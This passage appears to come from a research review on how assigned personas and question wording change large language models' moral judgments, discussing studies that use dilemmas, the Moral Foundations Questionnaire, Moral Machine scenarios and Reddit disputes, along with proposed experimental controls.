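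A near-unanimous choice can still come from a mild preference. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials with ten recent models and 20 dilemmas, all without a persona. The models rated how acceptable each of two courses of action was, and the difference between the ratings gave a preference θ (theta) between −1 and 1, with 0 as a tie. Huang then modelled the probability p of choosing the first course in a forced choice:

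p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s))

Here m is the push from the form of the question, and s describes how gradually the choice changes as the preference grows. A model with a small s switches abruptly from one side to the other near the tie. Huang's estimates of s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95.

If two models have the same mild preference (θ = 0.2) and the question favors neither course, the model with s = 0.95 chooses the first course 55 percent of the time, while the model with s = 0.03 chooses it 99.9 percent of the time. The forced choice makes the first model look undecided and the second categorical, though their ratings are identical. A persona could therefore make a model's choices more categorical either by strengthening its preference or by making it choose more consistently on the same preference. An experiment needs both ratings and choices to distinguish these two effects.

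Models don't necessarily hedge more when the listed options are removed. When Huang asked the models to state a decision in their own words, they committed to one course of action in 97.5 percent of 23,035 answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found more answers without a verdict, but their free format included no instruction to decide. The instruction may matter more than the list of options, although the two studies also used different models and dilemmas.

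### "Should", "should not" and the habit of saying no

The wording of a statement can also make a model seem more decisive than it is. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas, with 30 samples for each wording. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has a chance to rob a store. The model had to agree or disagree that he "should rob the store" or, in another version, that he "should not rob the store". The study counted agreement with the first statement and disagreement with the second as endorsing the robbery.

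By this count, four small open models endorsed the act across all the dilemmas 24 percent of the time when the statement said "should" and 77 percent when it said "should not". The rate rose from 25 to 34 percent for eight American commercial models and fell from 37 to 21 percent for four Chinese models. The small models' swing is less dramatic than it sounds, because they disagreed with each statement about three quarters of the time. Disagreeing that the man should not rob the store can also mean that robbery is permissible, or that the answer depends on details the story leaves out.

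To check the count, two people read 198 answers along with the models' explanations. Of the 102 answers that the count treated as endorsements, 39 (38 percent) were not, and in 25 of those the model opposed the act. In 13 percent of all the answers, the explanation contradicted the choice. Averaged over the 16 models, the simple count of endorsements rises from about 28 percent under "should" to 42 percent under "should not", while the estimate from the hand-coded sample falls from 34 to 26 percent, so the format had exaggerated the change and reversed its direction.

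Elkins and Chun also tried using a language model, GPT-4o mini, to label responses. It matched the human labels 81 percent of the time but never used the categories for doubt or refusal. A persona study that used such a model to grade free-text answers could miss the caveats it was meant to measure.

Larger models can also favor "no" regardless of the question. Huang asked models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. On a scale where −1 means answering "no" every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with reasoning turned off and 0.70 closer to zero with it turned on. By reversing the order of "yes" and "no" in the prompt, Huang attributed −0.70 of the −0.91 to the word "no" and −0.21 to its position. A model with this bias answers each question firmly, but its answers contradict each other. If a persona made a model more inclined to say "no",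 the model would look stricter when asked "May the nurse lie about the error?" and more lenient when asked "Must she report it?"

### Controls for a persona experiment

These results suggest four controls for an experiment on whether identity makes judgments more categorical.

1. Same placement. The instructions should stay in the same place, in the same words, in every condition. If the persona goes in the system prompt, the no-persona baseline needs a system prompt too.
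2. A neutral persona of equal length. "You are a devout Catholic who attends Mass every week" could be set against "You are a keen gardener who visits the park every week". Comparing the two separates the effect of a religious identity from the effect of having any character at all. Each persona should also appear in several of the wordings that Lutz and colleagues compared.
3. Free and forced answers. The model should answer the same dilemma as a forced choice, with "it depends" available, and in its own words. Each forced question should also appear in its opposite form, with the options in both orders. People should check a sample of the free answers for caveats.
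4. Repeated samples. A single answer can't distinguish a model that picks a side 55 percent of the time from one that picks it 99.9 percent of the time. Setting the temperature to zero makes this worse, because the model then gives nearly the same answer every time.

Repeating a few dilemmas many times doesn't make up for having so few. Huang ran 1.35 million trials, but his main comparisons use 18 dilemmas, and he treats those dilemmas, not the trials, as his sample. Suppose a persona raised one-sided blame from 71 to 78.8 percent, as much as the system prompt did in the Reddit test. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5 percent significance level, an experiment would need about 480 dilemmas in each condition, or probably fewer if both conditions used the same ones.

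## Questionnaire ratings under assigned personas

A forced choice can make a mild preference look absolute, so a persona experiment also needs ratings. Several large persona studies collect them with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a psychological survey. These studies mainly measure how stable a persona's ratings are and how much personas differ, not how extreme the ratings are. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the effect on extremity depends heavily on which persona the model is assigned.

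### The questionnaire and its two halves

The questionnaire has 30 scored items, six for each of five "foundations" of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For half of the items, respondents rate how relevant something is to judging right and wrong, such as whether someone was cruel, from 0 ("not at all relevant") to 5 ("extremely relevant"). For the rest, they rate their agreement with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue", from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). A foundation's score is the average of its six ratings. A self-scoring version, *The Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), gives totals for the average politically moderate American, which are equivalent to scores of about 3.4 each for care and fairness, 2.7 for loyalty, 2.8 for authority and 2.1 for purity.

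Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analyzed samples totaling 464,229 people and found that a statistical model fitted the answers much better when it treated relevance and agreement as two kinds of item. This matters for measuring categorical judgment because an extreme rating means something different for each kind. Strong agreement with a moral statement is at least a firm commitment, but someone who rates every consideration "extremely relevant" wants to take everything into account, which is closer to graded than to categorical judgment.

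### Robustness and susceptibility

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente gave the questionnaire to 15 models under 100 personas. The personas are short descriptions of people, such as a jazz pianist, a real estate developer or a deeply religious family member, and few of them state a moral or political view. Each model answered each item ten times per persona, one item at a time and at a low temperature of 0.1, for a total of 30,000 requests per model.

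Robustness measures how stable the answers are within a persona. For each persona and item, the researchers took the standard deviation of the ten ratings, then averaged these over all personas and items to get σ̄:

R = 1 / σ̄

Susceptibility measures how far the personas spread apart. If μ(p,q) is persona p's average rating on item q, and μ̄(q) is the average of those values over all P personas, then

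τ(q) = √( Σ (μ(p,q) − μ̄(q))² / P )

where the sum runs over the personas. Susceptibility S is the average of τ(q) over the 30 items.

Robustness ranged from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 and two Grok models, whose repeated ratings typically varied by 0.3 points, to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose ratings typically varied by less than 0.01. Susceptibility differed much less across models, from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

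Costa, Alves and Vicente then used η² (eta squared) to measure the share of the variation between models that comes from differences between families, where a family is the models from one developer. For robustness (on a logarithmic scale), η² was 0.963, so family accounts for nearly all of the variation. The researchers take this as a sign that post-training shapes robustness. For susceptibility, η² was 0.539, but sorting the 15 models into six families at random would give about 0.36 on average, and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.137).

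### Why neither number measures categorical judgment

The midpoint of this scale is 2.5. Ratings are whole numbers, so their extremity (distance from the midpoint) is 0.5 for a 2 or 3, 1.5 for a 1 or 4, and 2.5 for a 0 or 5. The table shows how five imaginary models would score if they answered one item as two personas, A and B.

| Ratings | Robustness | Susceptibility | Average extremity |
|---|---|---|---|
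| A and B always give 3 | Unlimited | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and B always give 5 | Unlimited | 0 | 2.5 |
| A always gives 2, B always gives 3 | Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A always gives 4, B always gives 5 | Unlimited | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| A and B each alternate between 0 and 5 | About 0.4 | 0 | 2.5 |

A model that always answers 3 ("slightly agree") is perfectly robust and as mild as the scale allows. Two personas that average 2 and 3 fall on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint, which raises susceptibility, but both are equally extreme.

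The same thing happens with real models. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, gave the same questionnaire and personas to models before and after training them on code with security holes, a kind of training known to cause bad behavior in unrelated tasks. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the share of ratings equal to 5 rose from 32 to 75 percent. Susceptibility barely moved, from 0.79 to 0.88, and robustness fell from 4.08 to 2.66. A researcher who saw only susceptibility and robustness would have missed the jump in extreme ratings.

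Costa and Vicente also counted how often GPT-4o answered 0 or 5 while playing the 100 personas. Before the extra training, it did so 19 percent of the time, compared with a third if ratings were spread evenly over the six options. Training on harmless code raised the figure to 48 percent, and training on insecure code raised it to 73 percent. There is no matching count for GPT-4o without a persona, so we can't tell whether the personas made its ratings more extreme. But the 19 percent does show that GPT-4o could play a character and still give mostly moderate ratings.

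### The extremity of three personas

Costa, Alves and Vicente published foundation scores, averaged over models, for three personas and for the no-persona baseline. Persona 25 is a traditionalist who insists on celebrating Christmas only in December. Persona 75 belongs to a hardcore supporters' group of the Turkish football club Galatasaray. Persona 86 is a skeptical statistician who worries about people misreading a technique for simplifying data. The last column below is the average distance of the five scores from 2.5.

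| Persona | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Extremity of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 | 0.83 |
| 25, traditionalist | 4.20 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.40 | 1.65 |
| 75, football supporter | 4.12 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 3.18 | 3.03 | 1.45 |
| 86, statistician | 2.91 | 3.51 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.02 | 0.93 |

The researchers chose the traditionalist, the football supporter and the statistician from 100 personas because their profiles differ strikingly from the baseline, so they are weak evidence about a typical persona. The traditionalist appears twice as extreme as the baseline, the football supporter nearly as extreme as the traditionalist, and the statistician about the same as the baseline. This fits the idea that a strong group loyalty or moral outlook makes judgments more extreme and a cautious profession doesn't.

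The increase also depends on the baseline scores. Without a persona, the average scores for loyalty and authority are almost exactly at the midpoint, so a large move in either direction counts as more extreme. The baseline for fairness is high, and the traditionalist's fairness score is less extreme than it (1.11 points from the midpoint against 1.91). Even larger changes partly cancel out in the statistician's total. Care and fairness moved towards the midpoint by 1.20 and 0.90 points, while the other three foundations moved away from it by 0.81 to 0.93. The statistician is therefore milder about cruelty and unfairness than the baseline, and more dismissive of loyalty, authority and purity.

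Averaging also hides extreme ratings. If one model rates an item 0 and another rates it 5, their average is 2.5, the midpoint of the scale. The baseline's authority score is 0.05 from the midpoint, although every individual rating is at least 0.5 away. Each figure in the last column is therefore a minimum for the average distance between individual ratings and the midpoint.

The published scores for each model recover some of the extremity lost by pooling. Calculating extremity separately for each of the 15 models without a persona, then averaging, gives 1.05 instead of 0.83. The individual figures range from 0.40 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.46 for GPT-4.1, which without a persona is as extreme as the pooled football supporter. The persona figures would also rise, but probably by less for the traditionalist, whose average scores are all well above the midpoint and so leave less room for opposite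 ratings to cancel. The gap between the traditionalist and the baseline is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table. Averaging over the six items of each foundation hides more extremity, and calculating how much requires the individual ratings, which Costa, Alves and Vicente have released for all 100 personas.

### Personas that raise or lower extremity

*Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026) directly compares extreme ratings with and without personas, but for a task outside ethics. Models labeled the sentiment of urban scenes on a five-step scale. With personas, 77.8 percent of the labels fell at the two ends of the scale, compared with 65 to 66 percent without personas and 35.3 percent for human raters. A similar experiment with moral judgments would come close to showing whether adopting an identity makes models' ethical ratings more categorical.

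An assigned identity can also make ratings less extreme. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave a Norwegian version of the questionnaire to six open models and compared their answers with those of 1,282 Norwegians. They measured how far each model's five scores were from the Norwegian averages, adjusting for how much people vary. A persona described as an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent reduced this distance by 44 to 77 percent in three models. One of them, Gemma 4, had initially scored about six points above the Norwegians on care and fairness (on scales from 6 to 36), so moving closer probably meant giving milder ratings. But the prompt also gave the model a "moderate" moral outlook, and following that instruction should make its ratings milder whatever nationality it is assigned.

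Andersen and Dichas also wrote two personas with opposite moral outlooks, one devoted to protecting individuals and the other to community and tradition. Switching between these personas moved the same three models' scores by 20 to 33 points out of a possible 60, adding the change in care and fairness to the change in the other three foundations. These large shifts show that the models adopt the outlook they are given, but not that their ratings become more extreme.

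The most extreme personas tend to have extreme views written into their descriptions. Costa and Vicente had models play eight "toxic" characters, including a cult lieutenant who treats betrayal as the worst possible sin. These characters rated care and fairness low, and some of their scores for loyalty, authority or purity reached the top of the scale. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, personas differed in 26 attributes, including personality traits set to low, neutral or high. In the models that followed these levels most closely, the high and low groups differed by an average of more than six standard deviations on a personality questionnaire. In research on people, a difference of two is already considered huge. The gap is partly due to similar answers within each group, which make the standard deviation small, but the models clearly exaggerated their assigned traits.

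Extremity is hard to measure this way because many models start close to the top of the scale, where a persona can hardly make them more extreme. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), models playing respondents gave the highest rating to all three items about obligation in 45 to 71 percent of responses, depending on the model. A difference of nearly 16 years in the persona's age changed ratings by at most 0.22 points.

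The other problem is that a model's ratings may not follow the scale's labels. Three of Andersen and Dichas's six models failed a check on two items with obvious answers, yet their scores looked close to the human average because they barely varied. Qwen3-8B had a 99 percent chance of passing with the normal scale and about 30 percent with the numbers reversed. With the Norwegian persona, its chance of passing on the reversed scale rose to about 98 percent. A persona could therefore change how extreme a model's ratings are just by making the model use the labels.

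### Inertia across demographic personas

If having any identity made models more categorical, even a random set of demographic details should do it. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, built personas from randomly chosen details such as age, sex, income, occupation, ethnicity, religion and country. They tested seven models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with three sets of 200 personas. For each moral foundation, they measured how strongly the ratings bunched together:

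I = 1 − H / log₂ 6

H is the entropy of the ratings, which is 0 when every rating is the same and log₂ 6 (about 2.58) when the six options are equally common. The inertia index I therefore runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for a single answer. A second measure, steerability, compares the distributions of ratings with and without personas and is 0 if they are identical.

| Foundation | Inertia | Steerability | Ratings in two adjacent options |
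|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.29 | 90.6% |
| Care | 0.46 | 0.29 | 88.5% |
| Loyalty | 0.20 | 0.47 | 68.1% |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.48 | 66.0% |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.43 | 61.9% |

Inertia doesn't measure where on the scale the ratings bunch. A model gets 0.61 whether it splits its ratings evenly between the two middle options or between the two ends. For care, the answers to single items suggest that ratings often bunched near the top. For example, over 90 percent of responses from Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o were "strongly agree" for the statement that hurting a defenseless animal is among the worst things a person can do. Ratings like these were extreme under almost any persona.

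Care and fairness ratings depended comparatively little on the assigned persona. Loyalty, authority and purity ratings changed more, but they spread across the scale instead of clustering at one point. This is evidence against a general identity effect, at least for demographic identities. *The Chameleon's Limit* found a similar pattern when newer models rated 131 ethical scenarios under 1,144 personas. The persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5 percent of the variation in ratings. In Qwen3-32B, both the most liberal and the most conservative personas mostly chose the middle rating on a sensitive question.

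Average ratings from the three sets of personas had correlations of about 0.99, but this is weak evidence for Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the bias lies in the models. Large sets drawn at random from the same pool should have nearly the same averages even if every persona strongly affects the ratings. Steerability of 0.29 isn't negligible either. If it is in bits, it could arise when a model gives the top rating every time without a persona and a lower one 47 percent of the time with a persona. In that example, personas would make the model less extreme.

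Some details of a persona clearly do matter. Lee and colleagues used a separate questionnaire about values to compare religious groups in three models. Religion had a large effect on how much the personas valued tradition, with a maximum difference between two groups of 1.42 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The maximum was 0.32 for universalism, which includes concern for everyone's welfare. The average tradition score was 2.48 for non-religious personas, 3.76 for Protestants and 4.32 for Orthodox Christians.

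Whether religion made the ratings more extreme depends on the rating scale, which the paper leaves unclear. The main text describes a scale from 1 to 6, with a midpoint of 3.5. On that scale, the non-religious average is 1.02 points below the midpoint and the Orthodox average is 0.82 above it, so neither group is much more extreme than the other. An appendix codes the answers from 0 to 5, with a midpoint of 2.5. On that scale, the non-religious average would be almost exactly neutral and the Orthodox average would be 1.82 points above the midpoint. The difference between the groups is the same on both scales, but it would suggest that a religious identity makes judgments more extreme only if the scale runs from 0 to 5. The researchers acknowledge that the effect may also reflect stereotypes about religious people.

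### When the identity belongs to the user

Fourie and colleagues, whose 12,000 conversations gave the user one of twenty professions, asked about ten acts drawn from the philosopher Bernard Gert's rules of common morality. Each model rated each act 30 times for each profession, always in a new conversation. The researchers then used η² to measure how much of the variation in an act's ratings came from differences between professions. These are five of the ten acts:

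| Act | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Depriving of freedom | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Breaking the law | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Depriving of pleasure | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Deceiving | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Fourie and colleagues conclude that the effect is concentrated on contestable acts. This is clearest in the gap between the most lenient and the harshest profession on their scale from 0 to 100. The gap was widest for breaking the law in Gemini and for depriving someone of pleasure in GPT-4.1 mini (36.8 points). The shares in the table fit this conclusion less well, because depriving someone of freedom is contestable but has some of the lowest shares. A share can be large even when the gap is small if a model's ratings for each profession vary little between repeats.

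Whether ratings were harsher or more lenient often depended on the user's job. Both models rated cheating especially harshly for a casino pit boss, and debt collectors tended to get harsher ratings in general. Judges often got more lenient ratings than average, but when a judge asked about breaking the law, GPT-4.1 mini's ratings were consistently near the top of the scale, while Gemini's were much lower and varied more. The models seem to have adjusted their ratings to how each job relates to each act, which a simple shift toward more categorical judgment would not easily explain. However, the study had no role-free condition, so it can't rule out a general shift as well.

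### What a number-only reply conceals

Suppose a model rates the nurse's silence about her colleague's error at 60 out of 100. The rating could reflect certainty that the silence is moderately wrong, uncertainty over whether it is very wrong or excusable, or a judgment that it is very wrong unless the hospital punishes honest mistakes. Only the first is a firm view of the act as a whole. A rating of 95 likewise doesn't show whether the model would allow exceptions.

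In Fourie and colleagues' study, the user asked for "the number only", and the models complied in all but 102 of the 12,000 conversations. In 44 of the exceptions the model hedged, and in 58 it gave no usable rating. The researchers could recover a clear number from 36 of the hedged replies. These ratings were systematically lower, and so milder, than the unhedged ones for the same act and profession, so dropping them would have made the models look harsher. Of the 66 conversations that ended without a rating, 58 were about breaking the law, so the missing ratings weren't random.

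The prompt in the study by Costa, Alves and Vicente asked for a number followed by reasoning, but the robustness and susceptibility measures use only the number. Sampling at a temperature of 0.1 also makes the model look more settled on that number than it is. Suppose a model would choose 5 over 4 by 60 to 40 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power before rescaling, so the model would write 5 about 98 percent of the time and look almost perfectly robust, despite being fairly undecided between the two.

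Andersen and Dichas recorded the probability that a model assigned to each possible rating, but then averaged these probabilities into a single score. On their scale from 1 to 6, a model that assigns equal probability to 1 and 6 scores 3.5, the same as a model that assigns equal probability to 3 and 4. Reporting the whole distribution would distinguish the two, but it still wouldn't show any conditions or exceptions attached to the judgment.

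The questionnaire item "It can never be right to kill a human being" is more useful than the total score for measuring whether a model allows exceptions. Strong agreement and strong disagreement are equally extreme ratings, but only strong agreement is absolutist. Comparing ratings of this item with and without each persona would directly test whether an identity makes a model reject exceptions, at least about killing.

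## Dilemma verdicts under political and demographic personas

Dilemmas require a verdict on a specific case, unlike questionnaires about how much loyalty or harm matters in general. In dilemma studies, a model's verdicts differ more between political personas than between most other personas. In one study, the gap was far larger than the gap between real people with different political views. Researchers often call this polarization, but two personas can move apart while both stay hedged, so the gap alone doesn't show whether a political identity makes a model's judgments more categorical.

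### Whom should the car spare?

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a driverless car should save when it can't save everyone. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, gave 10,000 such dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2. The dilemmas differed in nine ways, such as the age, sex, social status and number of the people at risk. Each model answered without a persona and then as personas in seven opposed pairs: old and young, male and female, rich and poor, more and less educated, religious and non-religious, Western and Eastern, and conservative and progressive. The political prompts used the words "You are a conservative person" or "You are a progressive person", with an instruction to mirror that persona's knowledge and abilities.

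For each of the nine things, the researchers calculated a preference score, which is the difference between the chances of sparing the two kinds of character. If a model spares the higher-status person 65 percent of the time and the lower-status person 35 percent, its score for status is 0.30. A score of 0 means no overall preference, and a negative score means the opposite preference. The distance between two personas is then

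distance = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² )

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two personas' scores on item i and the sum runs over all nine items. Suppose the conservative persona scores 0.30 for sparing people of higher status and 0.40 for sparing the young, the progressive persona scores −0.10 and 0.70, and the other seven scores are the same. The differences are 0.40 and −0.30, so the distance is √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.50.

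The distance between GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas was 0.48, larger than for its other persona pairs. The other two models also showed a large political gap. Among human respondents, age and gender made the most difference, while conservatives and progressives made similar choices. GPT-4o's personas differed most noticeably over social status. The conservative persona favored people of higher status and the progressive persona favored people of lower status, which reversed the model's preference without a persona.

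The comparison with people may overstate the contrast. Human respondents placed their politics on a slider, and many stayed near the middle. If the human "conservatives" included people only slightly right of center, the gap between them and the progressives would be smaller than the gap between committed partisans.

Very mild preferences could also produce a distance of 0.48. This would happen if one persona spared the higher-status person 62 percent of the time, the other spared the lower-status person 62 percent of the time, and they agreed on everything else. A preference score also does not show how firmly a model decides any single case. A score of 0.30 for status could come from a model that is 65 percent likely to spare the higher-status person in every dilemma, or from one that always does so in 65 percent of the dilemmas and never in the rest. Asking each dilemma several times would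 distinguish these two models. An easier check would use the scores that Kim and colleagues plotted for every persona and for the baseline. If the scores lie further from zero with a persona than without one, the model's choices depend more on single considerations such as status.

The study does contain one direct measure of commitment, which is how often a model clearly picked one of the two options. These are the percentages, with an average calculated over all 14 personas:

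| Persona | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 86.0 | 93.2 |
| Conservative | 97.4 | 99.8 | 7.2 |
| Progressive | 92.5 | 97.0 | 36.2 |
| Very religious | 89.9 | 94.1 | 6.0 |
| Non-religious | 97.4 | 78.7 | 67.1 |
| Average of 14 personas | 96.0 | 95.3 | 38.8 |

Adopting a persona usually made GPT-3.5 choose between the two options more often and made little difference to GPT-4o. Llama 2 chose much less often under every persona, and hardly ever as a conservative or a very religious person. Kim and colleagues attribute the missing choices to safety guardrails. They count refusals together with answers that discuss both options without choosing, so the figures don't show whether Llama 2 gave more undecided answers or more refusals. Its preference scores as a conservative also rest on about 7 percent of its answers, which may not be typical of the rest.

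### Blame in everyday quarrels

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, used more ordinary cases. They took 131 disputes from r/AmItheAsshole, the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used, and kept only those on which human annotators had split evenly between blaming the narrator and blaming the others. Four models judged the disputes as 500 personas, each combining an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Each time, the model wrote about 250 words of reasoning and then rated the dispute from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the others are), with 3 for "neutral / undecided".

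Ideology and personality affected the ratings most. Authoritarian-right personas blamed the narrator most and libertarian-left personas least. These differences were statistically significant, but with so many ratings even a small difference would be significant. In a similar test in *The Chameleon's Limit*, ideology explained almost none of the variation.

Personas made GPT-4o blame the narrator more, and made Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B blame the narrator less. With one of 100 randomly chosen personas, GPT-4o's average fell from 2.86 to 2.72, Llama's rose from 2.61 to 2.71, and Qwen3's rose from 3.15. These shifts moved GPT-4o and Qwen3 away from the midpoint, on opposite sides of it, and moved Llama towards it. The shifts are small. Reversing the order of the two possible verdicts changed GPT-4o's average by 0.13, about as much as the persona did, and Llama's by 0.34, over three times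 as much as the persona did.

These averages could again hide extreme ratings, but the standard deviation (SD) makes it possible to calculate a typical (root-mean-square) distance from the midpoint:

typical distance = √( SD² + (mean − 3)² )

Liu and colleagues published the necessary figures for an extra experiment. They told models with personas to judge the dispute as an outside observer, as the narrator, or as the narrator's opponent. If the published spreads are standard deviations of individual ratings, as their size suggests, the results are as follows:

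| Point of view | GPT-4o mean | GPT-4o typical distance | Llama 4 mean | Llama 4 typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | 2.72 | 1.22 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Narrator | 3.30 | 1.51 | 3.83 | 1.61 |
| Opponent | 1.82 | 1.63 | 2.28 | 1.44 |

Both models gave more extreme ratings when they spoke for one side of the quarrel. Of all the results in these studies, this comes closest to showing that an identity makes moral ratings more extreme. But those personas had a stake in the verdict, and a group label such as "conservative" gives a model no stake in a stranger's family quarrel. The paper doesn't report a standard deviation for the no-persona baseline, so the same calculation can't show what effect the original personas had. If the researchers' released data include the baseline answers, anyone could compare the share of 1s and 5s with and without a persona, and check whether the written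 reasoning with a persona contains fewer conditions and competing reasons.

Liu and colleagues then paired personas that disagreed and had them debate for up to five rounds. They measured confidence as the log probability the model assigned to its chosen rating. At the start, this averaged −0.22 (a probability of about 80 percent) for authoritarian-right personas and −0.29 or −0.30 (about 75 percent) for the other three ideologies. By the end, it was −0.01 (99 percent) for all four. Confidence rose whether or not the model had changed its rating.

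This rise is weak evidence about the effect of identity, because no models debated without personas. It also may not reflect firmer moral judgment. The model writes its reasoning before its rating, so the probability partly measures how well the rating fits that reasoning and, in later rounds, the whole debate so far, which is also in the prompt. A model can also assign 99 percent probability to a 3, the undecided rating, so a high probability doesn't necessarily indicate a categorical judgment.

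Authoritarian personas also reached agreement less often than libertarian ones and took longer to do so. That looks more like unwillingness to change position, although a debater can hold a mild position as stubbornly as an extreme one.

### Moving apart without becoming more extreme

The study that most clearly separates polarization from extremity is about politics rather than ethics. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models how likely they were to endorse a message, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). The models answered as a "typical", left-leaning or right-leaning social media user. The messages included 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine, half of which used a propaganda technique, such as name-calling or an appeal to fear. The table gives the average ratings estimated by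 the researchers' statistical model and their distances from the midpoint of 3.

| Persona | Propaganda tweets | Distance from 3 | Other tweets | Distance from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 2.10 | 0.90 | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| Left-leaning | 2.41 | 0.59 | 3.36 | 0.36 |
| Right-leaning | 3.43 | 0.43 | 3.43 | 0.43 |

On propaganda tweets, the averages for the left-leaning and right-leaning personas are about one point apart, which the researchers describe as polarization. Both averages are still closer to the midpoint than the typical user's, so by this measure the partisan personas are less extreme. On the other tweets, the two personas nearly agree, but both averages are further from the midpoint than the typical user's.

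These averages pool six models and thousands of tweets, so they could hide many ratings of 1 and 5. Antelmi and colleagues plotted how often each model gave each rating under each persona, which could show whether partisan personas chose the ends of the scale more often. The plots can't show whether a model added caveats, and the researchers note that such ratings don't capture uncertainty. When the researchers reworded the prompt and reversed the scale, a tweet's rating changed by 1.05 points on average, though some of those changes would cancel out in the table.

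The gap between the two partisan personas was smaller on news articles, at about half a point for passages with propaganda techniques. It varied by topic, and border security and immigration arrests were among the topics with larger gaps.

People also exaggerate the moral differences between liberals and conservatives when they imagine a typical member of each group. For *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) had 2,212 Americans fill in parts of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire for themselves and as a "typical" liberal or conservative would. Real liberals and conservatives differed by an average of 0.57 points on the six-point scale, while the imagined ones differed by 1.41. Even people who called themselves strongly liberal and strongly conservative differed by only 0.98.

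The gap between liberals and conservatives was more than twice as large for imagined partisans as for real ones, but the published averages suggest that the imagined partisans' ratings were only slightly more extreme. Taking the midpoint as 2.5, the average distance from it was 0.70 for real liberals and 0.78 for imagined ones, and 0.55 for real conservatives and 0.62 for imagined ones, an increase of about an eighth.

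This is because much of the stereotype consisted of caring less about some moral concerns. Real conservatives rated the relevance of harm to moral questions at 3.43 on average, but people answering as a typical conservative rated it at 2.46, almost exactly the midpoint. They imagined someone only moderately concerned about harm, which is inaccurate but not categorical.

### Caricature as an explanation

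A model may push political personas apart because it caricatures them, exaggerating whatever distinguishes one group from another. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), whose comparison of models with real Republicans and Democrats came up earlier, express this with a number γ (gamma):

predicted average = real average + γ × (real average − other party's real average)

γ is 0 when a prediction is accurate and positive when it exaggerates the difference. On ten questions from a US election survey, people guessing the parties' positions had an average γ of 0.44, while GPT-4 had an average of 0.89. The six models ranged from 0.59 to 1.66. If Republicans actually averaged 5 on a seven-point question and Democrats averaged 3, a γ of 0.44 would mean predicting a Republican average of about 5.9, and a γ of 0.89 would mean predicting about 6.8.

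Part of this may reflect the survey's wording rather than caricature. The question asked where "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party" stands, and a party's platform can be more extreme than its average voter. But the human guessers answered the same question, so the wording can't easily explain why the models went further than the humans did. The evidence for caricature is weaker for morality than for policy, because γ on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire ranged from −0.33 to 0.90 and there were no human guesses to compare it with.

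*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) looks for the words in a persona that cause the exaggeration. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from real people's answers to the same election survey, so that each persona could be compared with its source. A full persona included the person's demographics, ideology and interests along with three kinds of partisan statement:

- lists of what the person loves and hates, such as "You hate Donald Trump"
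- a party identity, such as "You are a strong Democrat"
- a past vote, such as "You voted for Joe Biden in 2020"

The researchers removed these cumulatively, in that order. After each step they asked the personas how warmly they felt towards each party on a scale from 0 to 100, which character traits its members had, and whom they would follow on social media. The main results are for GPT-4o mini.

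With full personas, the gap between warmth toward a persona's own party and warmth toward the other was 15 points larger than among the real respondents. Removing only the lists of loves and hates reduced the gap to the human level but had almost no effect on judgments of character. Nearly every persona still described its own party as intelligent, honest and generous and the other as hypocritical, selfish and mean, until the researchers also removed party identity. Willingness to follow members of the other party showed the same pattern. Party identity therefore seems to drive how these personas judge and treat people, while the lists drive how warm they say they feel. However, the researchers removed party identity only after removing the lists, so these comparisons don't show what removing party identity alone would do.

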